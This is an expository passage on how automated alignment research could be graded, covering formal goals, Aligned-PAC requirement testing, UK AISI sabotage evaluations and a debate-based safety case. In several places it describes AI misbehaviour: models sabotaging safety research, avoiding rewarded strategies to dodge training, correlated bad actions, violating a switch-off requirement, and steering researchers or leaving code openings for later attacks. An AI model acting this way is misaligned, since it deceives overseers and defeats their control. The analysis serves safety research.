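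A training method can produce many different models, depending on the data and on random numbers. If T(d, r) is the model that comes from data d and random numbers r, and G(M) means that model M meets the goal, the full claim for a given set of data is

G(T(d, r)) for every r.

Proving this requires reasoning about the whole training process. Graders could instead ask for a proof about each finished model and count the models that have one. But this would favour methods that produce models with simple behaviour, such as refusing every request. Anthropic's August experiments each trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The only evidence for the methods from those experiments is benchmark scores and audits.

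#### Interpretability findings and evaluations

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity that appears whenever a model lies. The pattern isn't an AI system, so it can't meet or violate a goal. To connect the pattern to a formal goal, someone would need a formal definition of lying and a proof that the model can't lie without producing the pattern. At present, researchers test such findings by changing the pattern and observing whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted. Carlsmith mentions a study that used this method to test an explanation of how a model worked backwards to a false answer. The test provides good evidence for the explanation, whether or not it helps show that any model is safe.

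Researchers who evaluate a model have to judge the test as well as the model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether leading models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. To grade such a test against a formal goal, researchers would have to prove that any model that passes the test meets the goal. A test with a limited number of questions can rarely support such a proof, because the model might behave differently on the next question.

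A formal goal could still improve evaluations by giving researchers models known to meet or violate it, which they could use to check new tests. Suppose researchers have 20 small models proven to meet the goal and 20 proven to violate it. If a new test passes 19 of the good models and 4 of the bad ones, it misses a fifth of the bad ones. Researchers would no longer have to rely entirely on their opinion of the test. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* describes benchmarks as translations of conceptual problems into measurable tasks, and people currently have to judge the quality of the translation themselves. Results from small models might not carry over to large ones, though.

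#### Overall safety assessments

An overall safety assessment ends in a probability that the next AI isn't scheming. According to Bowkis and colleagues, the assessment can even be implicit in a survey of a company's research staff. A proof could replace part of this judgement by showing that the AI meets the goal if certain assumptions are true. People would still have to estimate how likely the assumptions are to be true and how likely the goal is to be right, since neither probability can be derived from the goal.

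So a formal goal directly covers only finished systems. To grade anything else, researchers would need another theorem linking it to a finished system, and finding that theorem could be harder than the original research. The sixth premise is therefore weak if "enough" means most of today's alignment research. It would be stronger if agents concentrated on building systems with proofs, but that would be a rather different kind of research.

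### Partial credit

Even in a project that aims for a finished system, nearly all the work is on intermediate steps. A formal goal determines whether the final system is right, but not which steps towards it are better than others.

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a design with a complete proof each time it tries. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10%. So about nine times out of ten, all 1,000 attempts would get the same failing grade, and the grades wouldn't show which attempts came close. Research on more capable AI also has sparse feedback, as *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out, but researchers there can usually use a benchmark score instead.

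One remedy is to break the goal into smaller statements. Someone proves that if A₁, A₂ and A₃ are all true, the system meets the goal G:

(A₁ and A₂ and A₃) → G.

Each proof of one of the smaller statements then counts as progress. A checker can confirm that the implication is valid, but a valid implication can be useless. If A₁ restates G, the implication is trivially true and A₁ is as hard to prove as G. If A₁ is false, an agent could prove the other two statements and earn two-thirds of the credit for a plan that can't succeed. Someone with experience has to judge whether the plan is promising, which is a fuzzy task.

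Graders could also score how badly a system violates the goal. Suppose one design halts after 99% of stop signals but can't be improved. Another never halts because it lacks one component that would make it provably correct. The first design scores much better, although the second is closer to a proof.

Some valuable work would get no credit under either remedy. Harms discovered that a formula for people's power rewarded catastrophes. This discovery was probably more valuable than the formula, but nobody could have used the formula to grade it. Bowkis and colleagues name another important task of this kind: deciding which research directions deserve more people and computing power.

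### Many requirements instead of one goal

A complete goal may not be necessary. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) represents what people want as a large population of separate requirements. Its framework, Aligned-PAC learning, extends "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a standard machine learning theory of how well a system that learned from a random sample of examples will do on new ones. In the extended version, researchers draw a random sample of requirements as well as examples.

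Each requirement has three parts:

- a loss function, which scores the model's behaviour on an example, here from 0 (best) to 1 (worst);
- a distribution of examples, such as traffic situations;
- a threshold τ, which is the highest acceptable average loss.

The aim is to make the probability that the model violates a randomly chosen requirement as small as possible.

Their main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. Suppose 99.9% of the examples show ordinary roads and 0.1% show hazards. Model A has an average loss of 0.10 on ordinary roads and 0.90 in hazards, while model B has 0.11 and 0.05. Over all the examples, A averages about 0.101 and B about 0.110, so A looks better although it is far more dangerous. If the two losses are instead treated as separate requirements, with thresholds of 0.2 for ordinary roads and 0.1 for hazards, B meets both and A fails the second.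 A can't make up for this by imitating ordinary driving more closely, because it gets no credit for going below a threshold.

The framework also allows partial credit. A model can receive a penalty equal to the square of the amount by which its loss exceeds the threshold, rather than only passing or failing the requirement. Model A's penalty for hazards is (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64. A version with a hazard loss of 0.2 would still fail, but its penalty would be 0.01.

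#### How much testing is enough

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how many tests are needed to catch a model that violates too many requirements. The tester chooses three numbers:

- ε is the share of requirements that the model may violate seriously;
- γ is how far the loss must exceed the threshold for the violation to count as serious;
- δ is the acceptable chance that a model with too many serious violations passes.

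The tester then draws n requirements at random and k new examples for each, where

n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / ε and k ≥ ln 2 / (2γ²).

The model passes only if its average loss on the examples is within the threshold for all n requirements.

With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the tester needs 35 examples of each of 600 requirements, or 21,000 examples in total. If the model seriously violates a requirement, 35 examples reveal the violation at least half the time. If it seriously violates more than 1% of requirements, each requirement drawn has at least about a 0.5% chance of exposing a violation, so the model has less than a 5% chance of passing all 600.

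These numbers don't depend on the model's size or the number of requirements, which is a big advantage over a proof about billions of parameters. Stricter standards require more examples. Reducing ε to 0.001 raises the total to about 210,000, and reducing γ to 0.01 instead raises it to about 2.1 million.

The result limits only how often bad models pass. A good model can fail by bad luck, especially if its losses are close to the thresholds. The tester must also choose the model before drawing the test. If an agent submits 100 bad models and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. Drawing new requirements for each model and setting δ to 0.0005 would reduce that chance to at most 5%. This would take 1,521 requirements per model, so this simple kind of optimisation pressure is fairly easy to handle.

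#### Two open problems

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open the question of when a model that satisfies its training requirements will also satisfy new ones. Testers can find out whether a particular model does, but no general theory predicts how many requirements a powerful learning system must be trained on before it will. The paper gives a training method that puts more weight on requirements the model is failing. The trained model provably satisfies all the training requirements if the learning algorithm is good enough, but the proof doesn't extend to new requirements.

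The other problem is choosing a population of requirements that represents what people want. The population might contain thousands of near-duplicates and omit something important. An AI could propose requirements, but it might overlook the same things as the model under test.

The test can also miss a critical requirement that has little weight. If "let people switch you off" has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection on each draw, a tester who draws 600 requirements has only about a 45% chance of including it. Even if the test works perfectly, a model that violates only this requirement is well within the 1% allowance. People would therefore have to decide in advance which requirements are critical, and either test them separately or give them far more weight. This is a smaller task than writing a complete goal, because people can add requirements one at a time, but the second premise still has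 to hold for the whole collection.

### Grading the parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how Pfau's team at the UK AI Security Institute breaks such an argument into assumptions, theorems and experiments. This approach falls between testing alone, which can't cover every situation, and a full proof that a model always obeys a specification, which Pfau expects to be hard. For example, a theorem might show that a model is honest once training has reached a certain state, and experiments would provide evidence that training has reached it.

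*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI company that keeps a research agent in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works on a question for perhaps 12 hours and returns a paper, and the company then resets the data centre. The agent could sabotage the research, so the company trains it to be honest through debates in which one AI argues for an answer, another challenges the argument, and a simulated human judge decides the result.

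The case needs many kinds of evidence, including these:

| Claim | Evidence | How people could grade it |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play the game well | Proof | Proof checker |
| Further training brings little improvement | Training records | Inspection |
| The AI isn't avoiding strategies that would earn more reward | None that is reliable yet | – |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates | Comparison with known answers, where they exist |
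| Small changes in the judges' probabilities don't change the result | None yet | – |
| Serious sabotage would take many bad actions | Analysis of possible attacks | Expert review |
| The agent will take fewer bad actions than that | Calculation | Repeating the calculation |

The third claim is needed because an AI might avoid a winning strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues consider this a major gap and don't think anyone can yet make a strong case of this type. They also limit the agent to questions that don't involve value judgements, so they can define honesty as giving correct answers and don't need a complete formal goal.

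Dividing the argument into parts makes it easier to give partial credit. A team that finds a way to detect avoided strategies has made recognisable progress even if the rest of the argument is unfinished, and several teams can work on that problem at once. But each part's value still depends on the others, so an excellent proof about debate would be worth little if nobody could ever detect avoided strategies.

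#### Putting the parts back together

Good grades for the parts don't determine a grade for the whole. Suppose a case depends on four claims, each with a 90% chance of being true. The chance that all four are true could be anything from 60% to 90%, depending on how the claims are related.

The last claim in the table has a similar weakness. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, of which one is bad on average, and needs ten bad actions for serious sabotage. If the bad actions are independent, ten or more occur in about one run in nine million. But an agent that behaves perfectly in nine runs out of ten and takes ten bad actions in the other has the same average, and it would commit serious sabotage in 10% of runs.

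Bowkis and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the debate case, later gave an example of a part that remains fuzzy: judging how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the AI a company wants to release. They think breaking up the argument is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true of alignment research. Carlsmith also regards a safety case as partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an estimate of the risk.

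Asking another agent to repeat part of the work might be a weak check because, according to *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, independent runs tend to arrive at the same strategies and fail in the same ways. Bowkis and colleagues instead suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results that people could study carefully. Graders would measure how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from those results. A mistake in the original conclusions might still survive this process.

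Pfau also warns that an AI could give answers that are each reasonable while consistently steering researchers away from a promising direction or leaving openings in their code for later attacks. Grading the answers one at a time wouldn't reveal this. His team was looking for a way to train models to choose effectively at random among equally good answers, which would leave them little room to pursue a hidden aim.
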